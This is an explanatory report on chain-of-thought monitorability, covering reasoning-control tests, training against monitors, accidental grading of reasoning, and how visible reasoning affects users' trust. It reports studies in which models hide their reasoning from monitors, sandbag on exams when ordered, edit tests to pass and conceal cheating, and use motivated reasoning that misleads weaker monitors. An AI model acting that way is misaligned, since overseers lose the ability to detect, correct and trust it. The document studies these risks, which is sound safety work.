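A notice can make a model's reasoning less revealing only if the model can write different reasoning and still do the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of this ability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain keyword, use only lower-case letters or add a given word to every sentence. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that obey the instruction.

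Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had usually not misread it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning was harder to control.

OpenAI also told the models that a monitor was reading their reasoning, which raised their scores "slightly (but noticeably)". The notice made them a little better at obeying an instruction about their text, but this doesn't show that they would have changed the text without one. An automatic search for prompts that increased control also had limited success, because the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

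OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. But it did not know why controllability scores were low or whether they would stay low in more capable models, and it promised to publish the scores for future releases.

Six months later, OpenAI reported a much higher score for GPT-6 Astra, which obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed it in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported.

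The length limits matter because short texts are easier to control. Astra tends to write less than its predecessors, so comparing across all lengths would partly reward it for being brief. For the same reason, the 60.9% can't be compared directly with the highest score from March, 15.4%, which was not restricted to one range of lengths.

In its own controllability test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are higher than OpenAI's, perhaps because the tasks or the lengths differed, but both tests found a large increase from Sol to Astra. The institute also found that control became much weaker as the reasoning got longer.

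In one of OpenAI's examples of this change, three models were told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and then broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols, apparently to get around the instruction, but still did not comply. Astra alternated the letters from the first word. All three models solved the physics problem correctly.

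In a second, more worrying example, OpenAI asked the models a factual question and told them to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly. Anyone relying on the text would have seen clear English unrelated to the answer.

Astra could do this because it didn't need written reasoning to recall the fact. OpenAI also gave it maths problems it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and told it to solve them secretly while doing programming work. A monitor that could read everything always found the maths. This fits the earlier argument that necessary calculations are harder to hide than simple influences.

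Other developers report changes in the same direction but give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes the two results together as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

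Google DeepMind calls monitoring its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models", but says the model's reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). This finding concerns monitorability, and it is less clear whether controllability rose. Davies and Bearman point out that developers have no standard tests, which makes their results hard to compare. The three reports therefore can't be used to rank Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Argon.

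### From ability to behaviour

Every CoT-Control task includes an instruction to change the reasoning, so a high score shows that a model can do this when told to, but not whether it does so otherwise. The monitor that Duzan and Cooper Stickland used often missed more influences when the models hadn't been told to conceal them than when they had, so a model that can't hide influences on command may still produce uninformative reasoning.

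There is some evidence that models with more control over their reasoning are also better at hiding it. Across eight models, Haskins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between controllability and success at hiding reasoning from a monitor. The correlation is strong, but the sample is small, and the high-scoring models may have had other things in common. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) changed controllability directly by training a model to be more controllable. The trained model revealed less about hidden side tasks even when nobody asked it to hide anything, and its monitorability score fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

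A model that can control its reasoning can also make that reasoning more informative. When Yong and colleagues asked their model to be open about what it was doing, it regained much of the lost monitorability. OpenAI had less success with Astra on a set of impossible programming tasks, where models often cheat. Asking Astra to be less monitorable reduced how much cheating a monitor caught, but asking it to be more monitorable did not increase the amount caught.

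OpenAI tested more directly whether announcing a monitor has an effect. Astra seldom attacked a decoy system on its own, so OpenAI ordered it to. One monitor could read only Astra's reasoning. When the instructions did not mention a monitor, this one caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Explicitly ordering Astra to hide reduced the number further.

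Astra also wrote far less after the announcement. At the highest effort settings, some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions still caught all of them.

OpenAI interprets this as a tendency to evade monitors. But Astra was already carrying out an improper order, and its training may have led it to treat secrecy as part of such an order. The announcement also specified what the monitor could not see, so the effect may not come only from being told that there was a reader. The result is relevant to a company whose assistant might receive malicious orders, but it is much weaker evidence about how the assistant would write when handling an ordinary refund.

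A second test by OpenAI separates the two questions more clearly. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both followed an order to do badly on a multiple-choice exam, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Adding a sentence about the monitor made little difference to how often the monitor recognised Astra's deliberate mistakes. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, the monitor recognised fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could therefore hide what it was doing, but it didn't do so just because it was told about the monitor.

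An announcement thus had a large effect on one task and little or none on the other. Both the tasks and the wording of the notices differed, so it's unclear which caused the difference. The results don't contradict Mehta's finding on hints, because the models in that study were answering exam questions and hadn't been told to do anything they might have reason to hide.

### Shorter reasoning and false reasoning

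Suppose the phone company's assistant normally writes, "The customer is angry and the account shows only one charge, so refuse." After a notice about monitoring, it writes, "The account shows only one charge, so refuse." If the customer's anger influenced the decision, the second version leaves out part of the reason, but everything in it may be true. A claim that the customer's tone had played no part would be false.

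A monitor can miss the influence whether the model omits it or makes a false statement about it, so the detection rate doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing texts of the same length can help. If a monitor catches as much in short texts written with the notice as in equally short texts written without it, brevity probably explains the drop in detection. OpenAI compared Astra's decoy attacks at the same effort setting, but their lengths differed greatly, so brevity could account for much of the drop. In Yong and colleagues' hidden side tasks, the more controllable model revealed less even at similar lengths.

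A model may also write less because it needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take people 31 minutes. The equivalent time for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would make the estimate for Astra too high. But if the difference is even partly real, short reasoning from Astra is weaker evidence of concealment than short reasoning from an older model. Short reasoning also gives a monitor less to read, whatever the cause.

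Overseers can respond to missing reasoning more easily than to false reasoning. A program can detect a blank entry and send the model's actions for review, but it would miss a false explanation that looks plausible. The program would also raise many false alarms with Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra produced very short or empty chains of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even in tests that put no pressure on the model to evade a monitor.

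### An experiment with short labels

None of these experiments varied who would read a short label, and models could well respond differently when writing labels. A model can't shorten a one-word label, so the main effect of the Astra announcement could not occur unless the model left the label out. It could instead choose a vaguer label, such as "others" in the emotional-support dataset, or put "clarify" in front of what is really a refusal. Since models control short texts more easily, a model that can't reshape a long chain of thought may still be able to change a label easily.

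To test this, the phone company could send the same requests to its assistant under five conditions:

- no notice;
- an unrelated notice of similar length, for example about opening hours;
- a notice that customers see the label;
- a notice that staff read the label in a log;
- a notice that software deletes the label before anyone reads it.

The unrelated notice tests whether adding any text at all changes the labels. None of the notices should ask for accuracy or mention a penalty, because the effect of that wording would then be mixed with the effect of having a reader. Logging the labels without telling the assistant doesn't need its own condition, since the assistant's input would be the same as with no notice.

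The company would have to count the replies as well as the labels. With invented figures for 200 requests, a notice that customers see the label might lead to either of these results:

| | No notice | With notice, first possibility | With notice, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that read "refuse" | 64 | 52 | 52 |
| Replies that refuse | 64 | 64 | 52 |

In the first possibility, the assistant still refuses 64 requests but puts a softer label on at least 12 of them. Customers can now see the labels, but the labels are less accurate. In the second, the labels may be as accurate as before, but the assistant refuses 12 fewer requests because of who is reading. Whoever writes the notice can then influence the assistant's decisions without editing any labels.

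The second possibility leaves open how the notice changed the replies. With the notice a, the earlier formula becomes

P(y | x, a) = Σₗ P(l | x, a) × P(y | x, l, a)

The notice appears in both factors, so it can change which label the assistant chooses, how it replies after a given label, or both. To separate these effects, an engineer could copy the labels the assistant wrote with the notice into the same requests without the notice. If refusals again fall to 52, the change in labels is enough to explain the drop. If refusals stay at 64, the notice must have affected the replies other than through the labels.

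The company would need more than 200 requests, because chance could easily produce a difference of 12. Distinguishing a refusal rate of 20% from one of 25% would take about 1,100 requests per condition if each condition used different requests. Using the same requests in both conditions would reduce that number. Running each request several times would show how much the labels vary when the notice stays the same.

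## What happens when training rewards or penalises the visible steps

Training changes the model itself, so a way of writing that scored well persists after grading ends, whereas a notice about monitoring affects the model only while the notice is in its input. Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

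### How a grade can change a label without changing the reply

Suppose the phone company's staff choose the right label for several thousand old requests, and a grader gives the assistant one point whenever its label matches theirs. One customer asks for a refund she is owed, so the right label is "answer". The assistant usually writes "refuse", turns her down and gets no point. Because it picks labels partly at random, it sometimes writes "answer" and gets the point. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write "answer" for similar requests.

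The label-led assistant would now give most of these customers their refund, because its replies follow its labels. The request-led assistant would write the label "answer" but still refuse as often as before. A grader that reads only labels would give both full marks.

Further training can also make the label-led assistant behave like the request-led one. Let R be the total score for a label l and a reply y. Averaged over many attempts, a basic form of reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters in the direction

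R × [∇ log P(l | x) + ∇ log P(y | x, l)]

where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The first term affects which label the assistant writes, and the second affects how it replies after that label. Suppose the grader also gives a point for a quick reply, and refusing is quicker than checking the invoices. Writing "answer" and then refusing earns two points, while writing "answer" and then working out the refund earns one. Over time, refusals after "answer" become more common, and the label stops telling anyone what the customer will get.

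The company could instead award the point only when the label and the reply agree. The assistant could then earn it by writing "refuse" before every wrongful refusal, which would make the log accurate but leave the customer without her refund. To prevent that, the grader has to judge whether the reply is right, which is much harder than comparing two words.

### Penalising a model for writing about cheating

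In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested how a penalty affects a full chain of thought. They had been training one of OpenAI's most advanced models on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two exploits that let it pass without doing the work, and both spread to nearly all the tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating with or without access to the reasoning.

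| What the monitor read | First exploit caught | Second exploit caught | Both together | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| The same, plus the reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column is approximate because it counts a flag as correct only if it matched one of these two exploits, but the monitor was checking for any kind of cheating.

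Developers may be tempted to use a monitor this good to set rewards during training. To see what would happen, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model could edit the tests, although it had been told not to. A program counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about it. By halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

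The researchers then repeated the training with a reward that required the model to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This model wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the model's reasoning covered several ways to fix the program and listed files to check, but the model then changed a test so that it would always pass.

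Baker and colleagues gave the penalised and unpenalised models up to 32 attempts at each task and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and no more undetected cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, its undetected cheating began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's stayed low.

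A developer could in principle stop training just before that point and keep the improvement. Baker and colleagues could see where the point was because they designed tasks on which a program could detect cheating. Most real tasks have no such check, and a developer who saw only the monitor's results would think cheating had almost disappeared.

Hiding was easier in this experiment than it might be elsewhere. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and seeing the altered test would often have been enough to detect the exploit. Changing a test also takes little planning, whereas a complicated exploit might require the model to write out its reasoning.

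Whether rewarding a model's reasoning does damage may depend on how that reward combines with the reward for its output. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* argues that the two rewards can reinforce each other if the model has to do the right computation to produce high-scoring reasoning, because the same computation then improves its output. Its predictions held in two settings, one involving hidden backdoors in code and the other involving tracking a series of coin flips. For the phone company, rewarding the assistant for listing the dates and amounts on the invoices would probably be safe, since it needs them to calculate a refund. Penalising it for mentioning a customer's anger would be riskier, because it could stop mentioning the anger and still be influenced by it.

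### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the chain of thought unrestricted, even though the developer may then have to release a slightly less capable model or pay more to run it. They call this a monitorability tax. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI has committed not to directly optimise the reasoning of its frontier models, even to make it shorter or easier to read.

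*Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes a developer that relied heavily on a reward model to train its model's reasoning. The reward model gave higher scores to longer reasoning, so the trained model learned to write more, and the developer had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly.

Even developers that try to keep reasoning away from graders have failed to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three lapses. A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed reasoning in far fewer episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to keep reasoning from graders.

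Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that someone who knew what to look for could have found the larger error by checking 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of the samples contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For the earlier error, which affected under 0.01% of samples, the chance would be less than 1%. Redwood Research suggests checking for such cases automatically by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the grader's score changes. The phone company could do this with labels, applying the replacement test for the label effect to the grader instead of the assistant.

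In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders had access to a model's reasoning, and found that this had happened in some of its own training, including 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this probably had little effect, because access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

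Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but explains how averages could miss serious damage. If the model wrote that it wanted power in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked the attempt down, the model might learn to leave out such statements while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a chance of about 3% that training suppressed such statements. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

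OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and none changed the properties OpenAI was tracking, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research accepts this evidence for those properties, but points out that rare admissions might change after a different amount of training, and that outsiders can't judge those amounts because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

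Outsiders also lack basic measurements for comparing developers. Davies and Bearman proposed four indicators covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitoring works, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

### What leaks in from grading the reply

Hiding a label from the grader removes it from the calculation of R, but R still multiplies both terms in the formula. If replies that follow "clarify" score better than replies that follow "refuse", the assistant will learn to write "clarify" more often, even though the grader never sees either word.

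This is often desirable, because it is how a model learns to reason usefully. It causes trouble when the grader gives high scores to replies that only look good. Suppose the assistant tends to write polite replies when its reasoning doesn't mention a customer's anger, and the grader rewards politeness. Training will then favour reasoning that leaves the anger out, even if the anger still affects whether the customer gets her money.

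Training can also change a model's visible reasoning when only the reply is graded. The same parameters produce both, so a habit the model learns for one can carry over to the other. Baker and colleagues warn that training a model's replies to comply with usage policies could affect its reasoning. Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed such spillover and thinks it is plausibly a larger threat to monitoring than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

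Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this has already happened at Anthropic. He guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for the reply, so training pressure on one also shapes the other. Outsiders cannot confirm this.

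Developers can't avoid this pressure by giving up grading, because one of the main current methods of alignment training, as OpenAI explains, is to have a grader, usually an AI, evaluate a model's actions during reinforcement learning. But they can avoid adding to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company that wants to show users the reasoning should have a separate model summarise it. The original reasoning then doesn't have to meet the standards for published text, though training on the replies can still affect it.

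### Reasoning that argues for a conclusion

Training can also make reasoning misleading without making it less faithful. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner emphasises the reasons for a conclusion it already favours and plays down the reasons against it. If that process produced the answer, a chain of thought that records it is faithful, but it can still persuade a reader that the answer is better than it is.

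Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to favour one behaviour in each of five settings: complying with harmful requests, or recommending a risky option, a safe option, an immediate reward or a delayed reward. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring responses as examples to follow and the lowest-scoring as examples to avoid. They then gave the trained model a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour.

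As training progressed, the models disobeyed the principles more often and argued harder that they were following them. One model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the degree of motivated reasoning from 1 to 5, and the average rose throughout training. In 46 of 50 sampled responses, its rating was within one point of a human reader's.

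Howe and Carroll then had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judge whether each response followed the principles, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. In a growing number of cases, this monitor correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. In these cases, an overseer would have done worse with the reasoning in the log than without it.

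The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less often, in at most 2 of about 60 cases. This fits Baker and colleagues' point that if one monitor can detect a property from a text and another can't, the text contains the necessary information and the second monitor failed to use it. Howe and Carroll think the problem still matters, because companies usually monitor with small, cheap models.

Part of the increase in motivated reasoning may come from the instructions. In four of the five settings, Howe and Carroll told the model to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. Without this instruction, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

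A stage label has no room for an argument, so the model can't use the label to persuade a monitor in this way. If labels are free-form, the model can choose slightly more favourable wording, since "protecting the customer's account" sounds better than "refuse" and may describe the same reply.

### Reinforcement learning at large scale

Baker and colleagues penalised the reasoning deliberately, and Howe and Carroll trained a small model to misbehave, so ordinary training may be less harmful. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of frontier models did not materially reduce monitorability. This is consistent with the behaviour of the first model trained to cheat, which grew more open about cheating as long as nobody penalised it for saying so.

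The CoT-Control study, from the same period, was also reassuring. It measured how well models can control their reasoning when told to, and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this ability more than tenfold, as The Decoder reports. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to write its reasoning in a particular style.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, is more pessimistic. It studies two proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for monitorability:

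- **No-CoT capability** is how well a model can do tasks without writing any reasoning. The more it can do this way, the less a monitor can count on finding in the text.
- **CoT controllability** is the ability that the CoT-Control study measured.

Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. All of these make models more capable, so OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

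The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the CoT-Control study, but both could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding only correct answers might reduce control, while rewarding models for following detailed instructions might increase it. If this explanation is correct, "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category for predicting what happens to the reasoning.

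The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity. A base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, assigns a probability to each token of a text, and over N tokens its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models built on lower-perplexity base models can do more without written reasoning. This trend is hard to avoid because the purpose of pretraining is to reduce perplexity.

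Architecture matters because a fixed number of layers limits how much a model can calculate without writing out its steps, and some designs can relax that limit. A model with recurrent depth, for example, uses some of its layers several times for each token, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capabilities and ruled out both the architecture and direct pressure on its reasoning. It objects that OpenAI did not consider pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning. The objection is plausible, since Haskins and colleagues increased undetected deception by training a model on documents of that kind.

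Proxies for monitorability can change without monitorability changing to match. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

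An assistant can do its work without a stage label, and a single word is easy to control. Labels are already in the position that OpenAI expects chains of thought to move towards, so results on long reasoning, whether reassuring or pessimistic, give little reason to trust labels more or less.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Training can also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, so the reward is higher the more the reasoning helps to predict what the model will do. This training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

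The extra training improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through shortening, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict.

For a stage label, this reward would favour labels that differ whenever the replies differ, so the assistant would lose reward for putting "clarify" before both questions and refusals. But mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels ordinarily mean. An assistant that always wrote "answer" before refusing and "refuse" before answering would earn the full reward, so the company would still have to check that the labels were used in their ordinary sense.

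### When the log becomes a training signal

A log is useful for oversight only if someone acts on it, and many of the possible actions put pressure on the model. The most direct is to include the log in the training score. A less direct one is to use the log to decide which faults in the training tasks to repair, as Baker and colleagues did with their monitor's flags. The repairs removed exploits that the model wrote about, but any that it didn't write about could go on earning rewards. Baker and colleagues had seen no sign of harm from this, but they describe it as a slight evolutionary pressure towards hidden cheating.

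Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. Suppose the phone company trains three versions of its assistant, checks each one's labels for signs of wrongful refusals, and plans to release the version with the fewest flags. With invented numbers for 1,000 requests each:

| Version | Wrongful refusals | Share that the labels reveal | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| B | 100 | 20% | 20 |
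| C | 30 | 90% | 27 |

The company would choose B, which treats customers as badly as A and has the least informative labels. C would have been the best choice. The number of flags is the number of wrongful refusals multiplied by the share the labels reveal, so a version can get a low count by behaving well or by revealing little.

Picking one of three versions exerts far less pressure than scoring every attempt during training. But the pressure can build up if the company repeats the choice with each new generation of models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could also pass on uninformative reasoning.

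Selection can also help oversight. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. If low monitorability can hold a model back, selection disfavours versions like B. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to publish such evaluations. Developers must also make sure that a model which scores well on the tests is equally open elsewhere.

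The phone company would do better to use the labels to find problems but measure progress in some other way. Never acting on the log would also protect the labels, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping them. If the log shows that angry customers get more refusals, staff can correct the assistant's training examples for refunds without scoring any labels. They can then judge the result by reading a random sample of conversations with the labels removed, which would reveal B's 100 wrongful refusals as readily as A's.

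## What users and outsiders do with steps they can see

The phone company's staff can read whole conversations to find out how the assistant treats people, but a customer sees only what appears on her screen. If it shows the assistant's steps, she might catch an error in them and reject a wrong answer, or find them plausible and accept a wrong answer. She might also learn which wording makes a different label appear.

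Two acceptance rates help to separate catching errors from being persuaded. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. Catching errors lowers b, while persuasion raises b and usually a as well. If the assistant is right in a share q of cases, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose that visible reasoning makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the assistant is right half the time, people's accuracy stays the same. If it is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by 6 points, although they have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

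### Explanations and over-reliance

Many early studies seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time and people with AI advice 74.6%, but the AI alone managed 87.0%. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have improved their results.

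Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

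Experiments with language models have found similar effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. Only some of the answers included supporting details. These details made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question that might have exposed a mistake.

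In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI prediction more often when a neutral explanation came with it, but their accuracy did not change. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme ones may have put people off.

A rise in accuracy can also be less impressive than it looks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied an AI that combined several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. People correctly accepted or overrode its advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a separate recommendation for each kind of data. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the overall recommendation.

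### Reasoning traces compared with answers alone

Most of these studies tested arguments for an answer, not the chain of thought behind it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the two in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people who had finished secondary school maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow the subject but not enough to check the answers themselves.

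Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different display.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
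| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. People accepted more wrong answers only when they saw a one-sided argument that a model wrote afterwards to justify the answer. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

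The study is too small to settle the question. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could explain a difference of up to about 14 points in the acceptance of wrong answers. It could easily have missed a persuasive effect like those Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found.

The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. Full reasoning and two-sided arguments tie at 60.4% in the table because half of the answers were wrong. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with the full reasoning, 66% with the two-sided arguments and 59% with the answer alone. Accepting every answer would raise that to 90%, but people would then catch none of the wrong answers.

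Participants were also poor judges of which displays helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, although the argument played no part in producing the answer. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Most answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so people may have taken a confusing trace as a warning.

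### Showing the case against an answer

Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance, but other experiments had results in the same direction.

In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people questioned a language model and then rated how likely its answer was to be right. Some also saw arguments the model wrote for each of two possible answers. This group was more accurate than the others when the model's own guess was wrong. The result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested separately.

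In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, some people saw which words in a beer review suggested it was positive and which suggested it was negative. Others saw only the words that supported the AI's verdict. Seeing both sides reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people who saw only the supporting words were more accurate overall. Showing both sides may therefore also make people doubt good advice.

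Kim and colleagues also found that links to sources increased people's reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

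A stage label could show how close the decision was, though it can't present arguments. If the phone company's assistant gave "refuse" a probability of 51% and "answer" 45%, the screen could show both. A customer would then know that a small correction might change the outcome. None of these studies tested such a display, although Bansal and colleagues' participants did about as well with a simple confidence figure as with explanations. The probabilities would also give more feedback to someone trying to get round a refusal, because she could see that a rewording had raised the probability of an answer even when the label stayed the same.

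### Finding errors in visible reasoning

People catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each, with a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

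When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0% of people reported an error, compared with 66.3% when it included an invented detail and only 39.4% when it left out an important step. Some of that 39.4% may have reported an error out of general suspicion, since 15.5% did so when the reasoning had no errors.

Missing steps also seem to be common. Park and colleagues found omissions in about 56 to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models. Some people in the experiment may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, sometimes correctly. However, people who missed an error reported nearly as much trust in the model (3.12 out of 7) as people who saw flawless reasoning (3.23). Those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99. The difference may be partly because people who distrust AI look harder for mistakes.

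The tone of the reasoning also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues replaced cautious phrases such as "it seems" with confident ones such as "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with the cautious wording and 40.5% with the confident wording, but their trust barely changed. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have been better at judging the answers without it.

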